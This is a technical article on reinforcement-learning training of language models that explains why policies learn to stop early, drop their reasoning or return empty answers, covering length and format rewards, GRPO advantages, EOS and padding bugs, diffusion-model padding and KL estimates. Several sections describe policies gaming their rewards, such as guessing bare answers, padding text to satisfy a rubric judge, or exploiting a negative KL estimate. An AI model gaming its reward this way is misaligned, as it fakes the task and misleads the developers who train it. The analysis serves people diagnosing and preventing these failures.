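A fixed score of −1 or −10 for an unfinished answer doesn't mean much on its own, because preference training determines only the differences between a reward model's scores. Adding 5 to every score the model gives would change neither the human choices it predicts nor the ranking of finished answers in PPO. But it would raise every finished answer by 5 relative to the fixed score for an unfinished one.

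Huang and colleagues dealt with this by shifting the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. Individual summaries can still be far from zero, as their example of a single Reddit post shows:

| Summary | Score | Ends with an EOS token |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | −1.66 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning | −3.42 | Yes |
| Same model after PPO | 2.87 | Yes |
| Pretrained base model | −6.72 | No |

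The base model's summary repeats itself until it breaks off mid-sentence. Under the EOS trick it would score −1 instead of −6.72, which is better than the human summary's score and much better than the fine-tuned model's. If finished summaries of this post typically scored about −3.4, PPO would initially train the policy not to finish its summaries.

That is only one sample, but scores below −1 were probably not rare. If scores for human-written summaries are normally distributed around zero and vary about as much as the reward models' scores did on validation data, between 23% and 30% of them fall below −1. The incentive reverses as the policy improves. Once finished summaries score around 2.9, an unfinished one scores almost 4 points lower. Huang and colleagues report that their final models always learned to end their summaries, so any early incentive to keep writing didn't last.

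A score of −10 removes the incentive to ramble but makes it riskier to continue. Suppose that a finished answer would score F, an unfinished one scores T, and stopping now would score S. If the chance of hitting the limit is p, continuing earns (1 − p)F + pT on average. As long as F is higher than T, this beats stopping when

p < (F − S) / (F − T)

| Full answer (F) | Stopping now (S) | Unfinished (T) | Continuing pays if the risk of hitting the limit is |
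|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −1 | below 50% |
| 3 | 1 | −10 | below 15% |
| −3.4 | −5 | −10 | below 24% |
| −3.4 | −5 | −1 | anything (never finishing scores best) |

When an answer that exceeds the length limit receives a penalty of −10 instead of its usual score, stopping early can earn a higher expected reward. For illustration, if stopping now scores 1 and a full answer within the limit scores 3, a policy that exceeds the limit one time in five would average only 0.4 by attempting the full answer.

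This problem is calculated, and there is little sign of it in the results from Ivison and colleagues. Their PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on maths problems than models trained with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs without sampling new answers. With the best preference data, PPO also raised the average score on reasoning tests from 47.8 to 52.0. Their models' answers probably rarely came close to 1,024 tokens, and if p is near zero, the size of the penalty hardly matters.

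The penalty would be easier to choose if it were set relative to the scores of finished answers, for example two standard deviations below their current average. It would then keep the same position relative to those scores under a reward model with a different zero point. Ivison and colleagues did not normalise their rewards. They note that reward models can have very different output ranges, but they found PPO quite robust to this.

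### Token limits and length penalties

A low token limit can favour short answers even without a special penalty. In RLVR, a solution cut off at the limit usually has no final answer, so it scores the same as a wrong one.

Suppose a policy is right 70% of the time when it finishes its working and 45% of the time when it gives a bare answer. If 10% of its worked solutions hit the length limit, working succeeds 63% of the time and is the better choice. If 40% hit the limit, working succeeds only 42% of the time, and the bare answer is better. The break-even point is about 36%. The policy may instead learn to write its working more briefly, which is often what the developers want. But to learn this, it must sample compact solutions that succeed, and it may find bare answers first.

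Whether a token limit is too short depends on the task. The 53-token limit on summaries was at least as long as the longest human-written summary in the fine-tuning data, so it ruled out little that the policy needed. The same limit would rule out almost any written reasoning for a competition maths problem.

A length penalty charges for tokens directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* uses a simple form that adds

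δ × (1 − n/L)

to the reward, where n is the number of tokens in the reasoning, L is a reference length and δ is a weight. The bonus is largest when there is no reasoning at all. Say a correct answer earns 1, δ is 0.2 and L is 1,000. Leaving out 500 tokens of working then gains 0.1, so it pays unless it lowers the success rate by more than 10 percentage points.

Under GRPO, even a tiny length penalty can strongly affect training. Without the penalty, a group of eight wrong answers with 100, 200 and so on up to 800 tokens of reasoning has no effect on training, because all eight earn the same reward. With the penalty, their rewards differ slightly, and dividing by the standard deviation turns those differences into full-sized advantages. The shortest answer gets +1.53 and the longest −1.53, whether δ, which sets the size of the penalty, is 0.2 or 0.0002.

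A length penalty is therefore most dangerous on hard problems. On the hardest ones, most groups contain no correct answer, so the completions' rewards differ only because of length. The policy learns to give short wrong answers, and the pressure to shorten is strongest on the problems that most need long reasoning. When a group does contain a correct answer, the reward for correctness normally outweighs the small differences in length penalty.

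Developers can avoid most of this by penalizing only length beyond a generous threshold, as Liu, Yin and colleagues did in their GSPO experiments. Another option is to penalize length only in correct answers. This doesn't affect groups in which every answer is wrong, but among correct answers it still gives the highest reward to those that show no working.

### When only the final answer counts

A reward based only on the final answer gives worked solutions and bare answers the same average reward if they are right equally often. Bare answers gain an advantage when the policy makes mistakes in its working, when long solutions hit the token limit, or when the loss gives more weight to the tokens of short completions.

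*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes an extreme test of this. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, on copies of a single problem, sampling eight completions at a time and rewarding only the final answer, with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). One of the problems used this way was a geometry question that requires combining two parallel lines, a 130° angle and a right angle. A completion containing only the boxed number 40 could also earn the reward.

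| Measure | Step 1 | Step 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 510.7 | 45.7 |
| Accuracy on AMC | 39.8% | 25.3% |
| Accuracy on MATH-500 | 65.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy on OlympiadBench | 30.7% | 21.9% |

The three tests are sets of competition problems. Most of the fall in length happened within the first 20 steps, and accuracy dropped later. The much shorter completions still averaged 45.7 tokens, so at least some contained more than a boxed number, which takes only a few tokens.

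Training on one problem makes this failure unusually easy. The answer is always 40, so the policy can earn the full reward every time by memorising it, and writing out the steps only adds chances to make a mistake. Memorising a single answer would not work across thousands of problems.

Training on one problem raised accuracy on MATH-500 in 24 of 30 runs. These included all 20 runs on easy or medium problems, though their gains were often only a point or two. Of the ten runs on hard problems, four raised accuracy and three lowered it, one of them from 64% to 48%. In the remaining three, the policy never earned a reward, and accuracy hardly changed.

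Large training sets can still contain problems where working through every step lowers the reward. One of the harmful examples in the same paper asks how much a man spends on pills over 14 days. The model correctly calculates $41 a day and $574 in total, but the answer key gives $41. The correct solution gets no reward, while a completion that stops after the daily cost gets full reward. If a policy meets enough errors like this, it learns that the extra steps don't increase its reward.

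A larger experiment shows that the effect of an answer-only reward depends on the task. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two kinds of puzzle, using GRPO with eight completions per prompt, 120 updates and no KL penalty. In activity scheduling, the model must choose as many non-overlapping activities as possible from a timetable. In the longest increasing subsequence task, it must find the longest series of rising values in a list, keeping their order but skipping entries if needed. For the values 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, the longest such series is 335, 452 and 606, so the answer is 3.

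On the subsequence task, the policy dropped its reasoning after just a few updates and wrote terse final answers. But when Alam and Rastogi sampled 256 completions for each test problem and took the most common answer, it was correct more often than the original model's. The policy remained poor at identifying which entries formed the subsequence, so it was an improvement only for someone who needed just the number.

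The answer-only reward worked much better on activity scheduling. The share of problems with a correct majority answer rose from about 24% to 68%, and the share with the exact schedule correct rose from 0.4% to 34%. Both tasks used the same model, algorithm and reward, so the reward alone can't explain why reasoning disappeared on the other task.

A likely explanation is that the policy could estimate the length of a subsequence without finding it. Alam and Rastogi tried to predict each model's answers from simple features of the list, such as how often the values rise. These features explained none of the variation in the original model's answers but 74% of the variation in the trained policy's. This is only suggestive, because some of the features were themselves rough methods for solving the puzzle, so a policy that solved every puzzle properly would also give predictable answers.

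Shorter responses also accompanied better results in the study of problem difficulty. Training the small maths model only on problems it had solved in all eight attempts shortened its responses and raised its average accuracy over five tests from 30.9% to 33.6%. Training on the full dataset raised it to 37.6%. Training only on easy problems may usefully teach the policy to cut unnecessary steps, but it gives the policy little practice at problems that need many steps.

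The most severe shortening under an outcome reward was in the audio-reasoning run, where plain GRPO ended with an average response length near zero. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on about 40,000 questions about sound recordings, with eight completions per question. They define accuracy-only training to include a reward for the required format, which puts one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer. If this run included that reward, it didn't prevent the collapse. A completion can contain both pairs of tags with nothing between the reasoning tags.

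Audio questions may be especially prone to this. According to the paper, some of them depend only on hearing the recording correctly, and extra reasoning can introduce mistakes. Rewarding only the answer doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. Omni-R1, another group's audio model trained with an outcome-based reward, scored 62.2% on MMSU, a test of spoken-language understanding, compared with 60.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni without that training.

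### Rewarding a model's own certainty

Some researchers compute the reward from the policy's own probabilities instead of using an answer key. In code-generation experiments from June 2026, rewarding low token entropy led the policy to collapse into short responses. Adding a KL penalty changed how the training failed but didn't prevent the failure.

The entropy at one position is

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

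where the sum runs over all candidates for the next token. It is zero when the policy is certain of the next token. A program requires many real choices, such as what to call a variable or which loop to write, and each of them adds entropy. Stopping at once requires a single choice. If the policy gives the EOS token a probability of 0.999 and one other token the rest, the entropy is only about 0.008 nats. An average of 0.3 nats per token in a working program would make the program look almost 40 times worse.

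A reward that penalises total entropy directly favours shorter completions, because each uncertain token lowers the score. If the reward uses average entropy instead, it doesn't penalise length, and a long stretch of repeated text could score just as well as an immediate stop. Neither reward depends on whether the program runs.

This also suggests why a KL penalty might replace one failure with another. If the penalty for stopping immediately is too large, training can shift the policy toward another predictable output that the reference model produces more often, such as boilerplate. The penalty adds no information about which programs are correct. Only a reward that depends on correctness, such as one based on running tests, can provide that information.

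### Charging for an early stop

The most direct remedy is to penalise the early EOS token. *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient* (2017) applies a penalty of −1 whenever the model stops before reaching the length of the reference text.

In the earlier maths example, the penalty would lower the score of an empty completion to that of a wrong answer, so training would favour continuing.

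The penalty is the same whether the response stops one token early or 100 tokens early, so it doesn't favor half an answer over none unless another part of the reward does. A penalty proportional to the number of missing tokens would be more informative, but it would also reward every token up to the reference length, regardless of content.

Both versions can teach the policy to pad. If the reference answer has 80 tokens and the policy can answer correctly in 30, it has to add 50 tokens or be penalized. This matters less for tasks such as translation, where good outputs have fairly similar lengths, but it is a serious problem for maths, where one correct solution can be several times as long as another. For chat, a low minimum length would cause less padding and still rule out empty completions and many one-word ones, but it would also penalize correct answers to prompts that ask for a single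 word.

### Rewards for format

A format reward rewards the policy for including the required parts of an answer. In the subsequence task, Alam and Rastogi gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a completion that contained a reasoning section and validly marked answers. Response lengths then stayed closer to the original model's.

Even a format bonus of 0.1 can be enough to keep a policy using the required format, because dropping the format increases the total reward only if accuracy rises by more than 11 percentage points (0.1/0.9). GRPO magnifies a format reward as it does a length penalty. If eight answers are all wrong and only one lacks the required format, that one gets an advantage of −2.65.

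The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the bonus, because Alam and Rastogi also raised the token limit from 2,048 to 7,680 for this run. If some worked solutions had hit the old limit, the higher limit alone would have made reasoning more worthwhile. Running the answer-only reward with the higher limit would separate the two changes.

Longer completions didn't bring better reasoning. The policy with the format bonus was still poor at finding the exact subsequence, and simple features of the list explained 87% of the variation in its answers, more than for the policy that had dropped its reasoning. The policy may have learned to write a plausible passage and still estimate the answer. That would also be padding, but it would look like a success on a graph of response length.

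### Rewards for the steps

Developers can reward the content of the working as well as its presence. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded the policy for naming the exact entries of the subsequence, the share of problems with a correct majority sequence rose from about 8% to 42%, and the share with a correct majority length rose from 58% to 63%. A bare number no longer received a reward, and guessing a whole sequence correctly is much less likely than guessing its length.

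The results differed somewhat with partial credit, which rewarded the policy for each correct entry from the start of the sequence, with a small deduction if the sequence had the wrong length. The majority sequence was then correct on 40% of problems and the majority length on 70%.

Alam and Rastogi trained a policy on the scheduling puzzle with a reward only for correctly sorting the activities by finishing time, which is the first step of a standard solution. Accuracy fell to almost zero because the policy gave the sorted list as its final answer and stopped before doing what the prompt asked.

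The damage became harder to undo the longer the policy trained with the sorting reward. After 10 updates, switching to the answer-only reward let the policy recover. After 20, recovery was much harder, and after 30 the policy failed to improve even on its training problems. Combining equal rewards for the answer, the sequence and the sorting from the start gave the same accuracy as training on the sequence alone, but sorting didn't improve on the test set. A step reward therefore needs to be paired with a reward for the finished answer from the start, and even then it may add nothing.

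The audio-reasoning project used a more flexible process reward. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro processed each recording and wrote a list of criteria for good reasoning about it. During training, Gemini compared the policy's eight completions, proposed new criteria and judged every completion against the whole list. The software discarded any criterion that all eight completions passed or all eight failed, because it could not affect the advantages.

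The policy settled at a stable reasoning length, and its score on MMSU rose from the original model's 60.6% to 65.9%. Most of the gain came from questions about perceiving the sound, where the score rose from 42.5% to 52.8%. The score on reasoning questions rose only slightly, from 79.8% to 80.5%.

This method encourages the model to write too much, because a longer completion has more chances to satisfy each criterion. The researchers added the length penalty described above to counter this. The stable length depends on the balance between the reward for meeting the criteria and the length penalty. Either would cause problems alone, and changing the weight of either could upset the balance. The method also relies on a language model as the judge, which carries the risks of judges that accept stock phrases.

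### Making success easier to find

Other remedies are meant to make worked solutions succeed more often, so that short guesses have less of an advantage. The study of problem difficulty rewrote hard problems in reverse, giving the final answer and asking the model to find one of the original numbers. This preserves the mathematical relationship but can make the problem easier to solve.

Training on the rewritten problems gave an average accuracy of 36.9% over five tests. That is about five or six points higher than training on the original hard problems, depending on which of the paper's two sets of results for the original problems is used. One set averages 31.9%. The other averages 30.9% and is identical to the results for the untrained model, which suggests a copying error. The paper doesn't connect the gain to response length, so it is only indirect evidence about premature stops.

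The same study also trained a network to identify patterns in the policy's internal activity associated with reasoning. When all eight completions earned the same reward, the researchers ranked them by how strongly these patterns appeared. Average accuracy reached 38.4%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training on the full dataset. The ranking provides a training signal in cases where GRPO normally has none, but the policy might learn to produce text that triggers the patterns without solving the problem.

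In *Reasoning Under 1 Billion*, a small Qwen model's responses shrank to about 10 tokens under one reward scheme. The paper proposes a memory of earlier completions. The policy earns extra reward for resembling past successes and for trying something new. This can help when correct answers are rare, because one success can influence training long after the policy produced it.

Rewarding resemblance to stored successes encourages the policy to show its working when most of those successes are worked solutions. If the policy has already begun to guess, the memory will also contain bare answers that happened to be right, and the reward will reinforce them. The reward for novelty has the opposite weakness, because random text is also new. Developers could reduce the risk of reinforcing guesses by storing only completions that include both the working and the right answer, but they would need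 a reliable way to check the working.

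## How training code handles the end-of-sequence token

A policy can learn from rewards where to stop only if the training code correctly identifies where each completion ends. Most documented mistakes in doing this make the model keep generating text after its answer. The clearest measured case of the opposite problem, empty or nearly empty answers, comes from diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right.

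### One completion through a training step

Suppose the policy replies "Hello world" and the code gives every completion six positions:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample six tokens | Hello | world | EOS | The | sky | is |
| Cut at the first EOS token and pad | Hello | world | EOS | padding | padding | padding |
| Apply the loss mask | count | count | count | ignore | ignore | ignore |
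| Compute log-probabilities | −1.6 | −0.7 | −2.3 | – | – | – |
| Read the reward model's score | – | – | score | – | – | – |

The first two rows follow a procedure that Huang and colleagues, who trained the summarisation models discussed earlier, suspect OpenAI used in 2020. In this procedure, the sampler always draws 48 tokens, even after an EOS token, and a later step replaces everything after the first EOS token with padding.

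If the training code doesn't cut the text at the first EOS token, the reward model also scores the text after it. A stray EOS token in the middle of an answer then lowers the reward only slightly, because the rest of the answer can still raise it. Users would see the answer break off at the stray token, since their software stops at the first EOS token. This error could therefore cause premature stops, although it doesn't specifically reward adding more EOS tokens.

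Training code also has to match each log-probability to the right token. A network's output at one position gives the probabilities for the next token, so the probability of stopping after "world" comes from the output at "world". Training code therefore shifts the sequence by one token, as Hugging Face's documentation for its supervised fine-tuning tool, *SFT Trainer*, explains. Without the shift, an update for the EOS token would change the probabilities for what follows EOS, which users never see. The policy would learn nothing useful about stopping, but the error would also spoil the updates for every other token, so developers should notice it quickly.

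### Where the code reads the reward

Huang and colleagues' reward models give a meaningful score only at the EOS token. Their scores at other positions were almost always negative. For the earlier example summary, which ended with "leave me alone?", the last scores were −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the EOS token.

To find the right position, the code searches for the first padding token and steps back one place, from position 4 to position 3 in the table above. If padding and EOS are the same token, the search stops at position 3 instead, and stepping back lands on "world".

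In the example summary, this mistake would lower the score from 0.65 to 0.24. The score also wouldn't reflect the policy's decision to stop, because the score at the last word depends only on the text up to that word and would be the same if the policy had kept writing.

For an empty completion, the code uses the reward model's score at the last token of the prompt, so every empty completion to that prompt receives the same score. This score is probably negative, like most scores before the end of a summary, although nothing in the reward model's training ensures that it is. A negative score would discourage empty completions.

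The shared token does no harm here if the code that trained the reward model also stepped back to the last word. The reward model would then have learned to put its meaningful score there, and the policy's training code would read the score from the right place.

### Rows of trailing EOS tokens

An older PPO example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* fills unused positions with the EOS token. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* recommends the same setting because most models of this kind have no separate padding token. For example, if "Hello world" takes up two of six positions, the other four contain EOS tokens, but the policy generated only the first of these. A long row of EOS tokens at the end of a logged sample therefore doesn't indicate a collapse. If the completion is empty, the row starts at the first position.

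Newer code makes the EOS token easier to distinguish from padding. The sample logs in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* show one EOS token followed by separate padding markers. The page also lists a count of generated EOS tokens, which it says may indicate the number of complete responses. If a program used the same token for both purposes and counted it after padding, "Hello world" would add four to the count and an empty completion would add six. The count would rise as answers got shorter, even though each answer still ended only once. Logging the position of the first EOS token is safer.

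### When the mask hides every EOS token

In supervised fine-tuning, each position has a label, which is the token the model should predict there. The loss ignores positions labeled −100. A common routine in Hugging Face's software identifies padding by its token ID and sets those labels to −100. If padding and EOS share an ID, the routine also sets the label for the real EOS token at the end of every answer to −100, so the model isn't trained to predict EOS when an answer is complete.

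Huang and colleagues advise against sharing the token for this reason, and say that models trained this way often don't stop writing. In the forum thread *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*, a user whose model always ran to the length limit traced the fault to this routine, and others reported the same problem. The blog post *mistral sft trainer cannot generate eos token* (2024) describes a fine-tuned Mistral model that didn't produce its end-of-turn marker in any test case.

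The EOS token can also be missing from the training data. In *Learning to generate EOS tokens*, vwxyzjn reported that some fine-tuned models never learned to stop because Hugging Face's trainer didn't always add an EOS token to the examples. (Huang and colleagues' code is published under the same account name, so this probably isn't an independent observation.) Masking causes the same symptom, but the last few labels of a prepared example show which fault is present, because a masked EOS token is still there with the label −100.

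A model can still learn to stop when the end-of-sequence token is masked during training. In *PAD token set to EOS*, PereLluis13 pointed out that a published model's training recipe seemed to mask the end tokens, yet the model still appeared able to end its turns. No one in the thread established why.

One possible explanation is that a masked position doesn't raise or lower the probability of the EOS token. The remaining targets are all ordinary text, and each lowers the EOS score in proportion to the EOS probability at that position, which is tiny mid-sentence. A model that already ended its answers properly could therefore keep most of that behavior, while a base model without it would have no way to learn it.

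Using the same token for padding and end-of-sequence (EOS) is safe if the code builds its mask from the length of each answer instead of from token IDs. In *pad_token and eos_token are the same*, prudant asked how a Qwen base model could know when to stop. A member of the Qwen team replied that the padding token's ID could be anything, as long as the masking code treats it as padding. GRPO code meets this condition if it finds the first EOS token and keeps everything up to and including it.

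A fine-tuned model that rarely stops may still stop too early after reinforcement learning. Many of its first completions would hit the token limit, and as the previous section showed, a very low score for unfinished answers then makes stopping early safer.

### An EOS token just outside the mask

A mask that keeps only the positions before the first EOS token, rather than those up to and including it, leaves the real EOS token out of the loss.

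In GRPO, this greatly weakens what the policy learns about empty completions. As before, an empty completion with advantage A moves the EOS token's score z at the first position by (1 − q)A, and a non-empty one moves it by −qA, where q is the probability of stopping there. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the total change in z equals the sum of the empty completions' advantages if the loss gives every first token the same weight.

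If the mask excludes the EOS token, empty completions contribute nothing to the update of z. Non-empty completions still move z in the correct direction, but their total contribution is the correct update multiplied by q, the stop probability. When q is 0.01, the update is a hundredth of its correct size. This bug would therefore slow both a collapse into empty completions and the recovery from one. A policy that returns 30% empty completions would still recover, but at 30% of the normal speed.

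If the mask excludes the end-of-sequence token, an empty completion has no counted tokens. GRPO then divides zero by zero when it averages over the completion's tokens, and unless the code guards against this, the result can make the loss for the whole batch undefined.

For longer completions, the error means that training on a good answer reinforces every decision to keep writing but not the decision to stop. Training on a bad answer makes each decision to continue a little less likely, so the overall effect on length depends on the mix of good and bad answers. These effects are deduced from arithmetic, while the bug reports above concern supervised fine-tuning, where losing the EOS token plainly leads to models that keep writing past the end of an answer.

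### When padding stays in the loss

The opposite mistake is to leave padding in the loss. Suppose a training example has 512 positions, the answer takes up 32 of them, and EOS tokens fill the other 480. One EOS token ends the answer, and the other 479 are padding. If the mask doesn't exclude the padding, 94% of the training targets are EOS tokens.

In a model that writes from left to right, the 479 extra targets teach only that an EOS token follows an EOS token. The target at the first position is still the first word of the answer, and the target in mid-sentence is still the next word. The extra training has no effect in use because the software stops at the first EOS token.

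The mistake still makes the average loss misleading. If the loss averages over all 512 positions, the answer's text gets only 6% of the weight. The model quickly learns to repeat the EOS token, so the average loss falls close to zero even if the model has learned little about answering.

The extra training could also make EOS more likely at the first position, because all positions share the same EOS token. Shi and colleagues' experiment with translation models suggested such an effect. Hundreds of padding targets per example could strengthen it, especially before the network has learned to tell a position after an EOS token from one before it.

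In reinforcement learning, padding tokens included in the loss also receive the completion's advantage. A three-token completion in a 512-position row has 509 padding tokens, so when padding uses the EOS token, nearly all the tokens counted in its update are EOS tokens. The optimiser raises their probability if the completion scores above average and lowers it if the completion scores below. This directly affects only positions after the end, where it is harmless, but any effect that spread to earlier positions would strengthen the reward's existing preference for shorter or longer completions.

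#### Empty answers from diffusion models

A diffusion language model starts with a fixed number of blanks and fills them in any order, usually choosing the positions where it is most confident. It has to learn what belongs in the unused positions, so its training can't leave the padding out of the loss. Two leading open diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, use the EOS token as padding.

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Padding*, measured the effect of padding with EOS tokens. They fine-tuned the base versions of LLaDA and Dream on half a million example replies, without reinforcement learning. They trained one version of each model on replies padded with EOS tokens, and another on replies that ended with a single EOS token followed by a repeating cycle of seven different padding tokens. All other training settings were the same.

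The table gives results with 1,024 positions available. Length is the mean number of tokens before the first EOS token, and HumanEval is a programming test.

| Model and test | Length, EOS padding | Accuracy, EOS padding | Length, cyclic padding | Accuracy, cyclic padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, MATH | 1.4 | 0.9% | 285.7 | 34.3% |
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 10.6 | 40.2% | 115.7 | 79.6% |
| LLaDA, HumanEval | 13.7 | 20.7% | 129.3 | 40.2% |
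| Dream, MATH | 0.1 | 0.0% | 942.0 | 34.3% |
| Dream, GSM8K | 3.1 | 9.1% | 142.8 | 77.3% |
| Dream, HumanEval | 10.6 | 22.6% | 130.2 | 48.8% |

Dream's mean of 0.1 tokens on MATH implies that at least about 90% of its answers were empty. The other low figures reflect answers that were nearly empty or very short. The MATH and GSM8K results come from random subsets of a little over 100 problems each, but the gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

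The collapse starts at the end of the row, where most training examples have padding. Before the model has written anything, it therefore gives the EOS token a probability close to 1 at the last positions. The decoder first fills in the positions where the model is most confident, so it begins by placing EOS tokens at the end. Each one makes an EOS token more likely at the positions before it, and the EOS tokens spread backwards until they reach the start of the answer.

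As a result, more space gives shorter answers. Kim and colleagues asked the standard instruction-tuned LLaDA for a factorial function. It wrote a working one when it had 128 positions available, but when it had 1,024, it wrote "Sure," and filled the rest with EOS tokens.

With a single padding token separate from EOS, LLaDA's accuracy on MATH rose to 21.9%, but its accuracy on GSM8K was only 15.9%, lower than with EOS padding. That one token still filled most of the late positions, so the model still predicted it with very high confidence. Using three different padding tokens raised GSM8K accuracy to 58.3% and using seven raised it to 79.6%, but using twenty brought no clear further gain.

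The order in which the model fills in tokens matters as much as the training. Kim and colleagues also split LLaDA's sequence into 16 blocks and had the model finish each block before starting the next. This way, the same EOS-padded model averaged 305.4 tokens on MATH and got 25.7% right. Its weights hadn't changed, but the decoder could no longer put EOS tokens at the far end before filling in the earlier blocks.

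That result is a reason not to expect the same collapse in ordinary chat models, which always write from left to right. Kim and colleagues call EOS padding harmless in these models because training for these models leaves padding out of the loss. They didn't test what happens when a bug includes padding in the loss.

Repairing existing diffusion models takes fairly little compute. One pass over the half-million examples with cyclic padding took about six GPU-hours and raised the instruction-tuned LLaDA's mean answer length on MATH from 1.4 to 252.9 tokens. Lowering the EOS token's probability during decoding works less well, because the model then often continues past the end of its answer and repeats itself.

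### Forced minimum lengths

A developer who sees empty completions during training may set a minimum length. The sampler then sets the EOS token's probability to zero until the completion is long enough, and rescales the other tokens' probabilities to sum to one. Empty completions disappear from the logs, but the policy itself may still give EOS as high a probability as before.

When training code blocks the EOS token at the first position, the policy never produces an empty completion, so it never receives a low reward for one. The advantages of the remaining tokens average zero if the baseline is accurate, so their effects on the EOS score cancel. A policy that starts with a 30% probability of stopping immediately could therefore keep that probability through the whole run. Users whose software sets no minimum length would then get empty completions 30% of the time.

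#### How the KL estimate turns negative

A forced minimum length also interferes with the KL penalty. Training code usually estimates the KL divergence from log(π/π_ref) for the sampled tokens. The true divergence is never negative, but the estimate is correct on average only if the tokens come from the policy's own distribution.

Suppose there are only two possible first tokens, EOS and "The". The policy gives EOS a probability of 0.99 and "The" 0.01, while the reference model reverses these probabilities. The true divergence is 0.99 × ln(99) − 0.01 × ln(99), or about 4.5. But the sampler has to pick "The", for which the log-ratio is ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6. The code's estimate of the divergence is therefore negative, even though the policy has drifted very far from the reference model.

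What this does to the hidden stop probability depends on where the KL term enters the calculation. With β at 0.05, the first position gives:

| Use of the KL estimate | Contribution | Direct effect on the hidden stop probability |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted from the reward | Bonus of 0.23 | None on average with an accurate baseline |
| Added to the loss as a plain log-ratio | −0.23 | Raises it |
| Added to the loss in GRPO's form | +4.7 | Lowers it |

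The code treats the KL penalty in the reward as a constant. The bonus of 0.23 goes to "The", the token the policy was forced to write. If the baseline doesn't yet predict the bonus, the update makes "The" more likely, which lowers the stop probability. Once the baseline predicts the bonus, this effect disappears.

But the total reward is still higher when the hidden stop probability is high, and the policy can raise that probability through its choice of earlier tokens. With a minimum length of ten tokens, some opening words will lead to positions where the policy gives stopping a high probability. Each forced token there earns a bonus, and training credits the opening words for it. Ten bonuses of 0.23 add up to 2.3, more than a standard deviation of the scores from Huang and colleagues' reward models. The policy could therefore learn to begin its answers with words that make stopping more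 likely, even if training never directly raises the EOS token's probability.

When the KL term is in the loss, the optimiser reduces the log-ratio directly. With a plain log-ratio, this makes a sampled token such as "The" less likely, which raises the stop probability q. The upward push on the EOS score is βq, so it strengthens as q grows. Under ordinary sampling, sampled EOS tokens push the score down, and the two effects cancel exactly on average. Blocking the EOS token removes the downward push.

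GRPO's original formula uses a different estimate:

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

This is never negative. For "The", it equals 99 − 4.6 − 1, or about 93.4, and it falls as the policy's probability for "The" rises towards the reference model's. Minimising it therefore lowers the hidden stop probability. Setting β to zero, which Hugging Face describes as common practice in GRPO, also removes the problem.

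#### What the documentation recommends

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that a minimum length can make the KL estimate negative, and that exploiting this can be easier for a model than learning the real task. It recommends turning the minimum off by setting it to −1 and sampling from the full distribution, because restricting the sampler to the most likely tokens can cause the same problem.

The FAQ's explanation appears to be wrong in describing the policy as giving the EOS token a very low probability and all other tokens very high ones. In the two-token example, that would make the log-ratio for "The" slightly positive. A forum thread, *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, quotes the passage with the probabilities reversed, so that EOS has a very high one, and this version does produce a negative estimate.

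A negative KL estimate in a log doesn't prove that a minimum length caused it. In *Unstable PPO training*, a forum user reported an estimate of −5,529.82 and a software warning that pointed to the generation settings. At −4.6 per forced token, reaching that figure would take about 1,200 forced tokens. The same run had an average probability ratio above 2 × 10¹⁵ and ended in undefined numbers, which suggests a more general numerical failure. The user had tried to fix the problem by setting a minimum length, without success.

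### End tokens that don't match

The chat template, the trainer and the sampler all have to use the same end token. The template inserts it after each message, the trainer uses it to cut and mask completions, and the sampler stops when the policy emits it. The three can easily end up using different tokens with models such as Qwen's, which have separate tokens for the end of a document and the end of a turn.

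In an example from Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the template for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B already closes each turn with the end-of-turn token, but the developer has to set that token as the EOS token in the trainer's settings for responses to end correctly.

*Mask Your User Tokens* (2024), a blog post about training only on the assistant's side of a conversation, gives an example in which the end-of-turn token after each assistant message keeps its label, but the final EOS token is labeled −100, which excludes it from the loss. The model therefore learns to end its turn but not the document. This works well if the sampler stops at the end-of-turn token. If the sampler stops only at the EOS token, the model can continue past its turn, perhaps into an invented user message.

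According to Forgather's guide, the setting to check for Hugging Face's generation function is the list of EOS tokens in the model's generation configuration. If the list is missing, only the length limit stops the model. If it contains the wrong token, the function checks for a token that the model may never produce.

The sampler can also cut answers short if its list of stop tokens mistakenly includes a token that the chat format uses inside a reply. Some formats, for example, use a special token to separate a request to a calculator from the text that follows it. The sampler then stops at that token even though the policy would have continued, and in training the policy receives a reward for the incomplete answer.

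A disagreement between the sampler and the trainer can cause training to reward early stops. Suppose the policy ends its answers with the end-of-turn token and the sampler stops correctly, but the trainer checks only for the end-of-document token. If the end-of-document token is also used for padding, the trainer treats the first padding token as the ending, which is one position late and does little harm. With any other padding token, the trainer finds no ending and treats every finished answer as unfinished.

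The effect on training depends on how the code scores unfinished answers. If no answer finishes, the rule Huang and colleagues used gives every answer −1, so there are no differences in score to learn from. Hugging Face's PPO trainer instead subtracts a fixed penalty from each score, 1.0 in its example commands. The baseline can offset a penalty that applies to every answer, so training can continue almost normally.

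The danger arises when the policy occasionally samples the end-of-document token and the sampler also accepts it. The completion then avoids the penalty, however short it is. An empty completion that ends this way would earn more reward than a penalized full answer unless the reward model scored the full answer more than 1.0 higher. The policy might just learn to end its full answers with the end-of-document token, which would be harmless. But on prompts where its answers score poorly, it could find the empty completion first.

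## Telling a learned early stop from a decoding or serving fault

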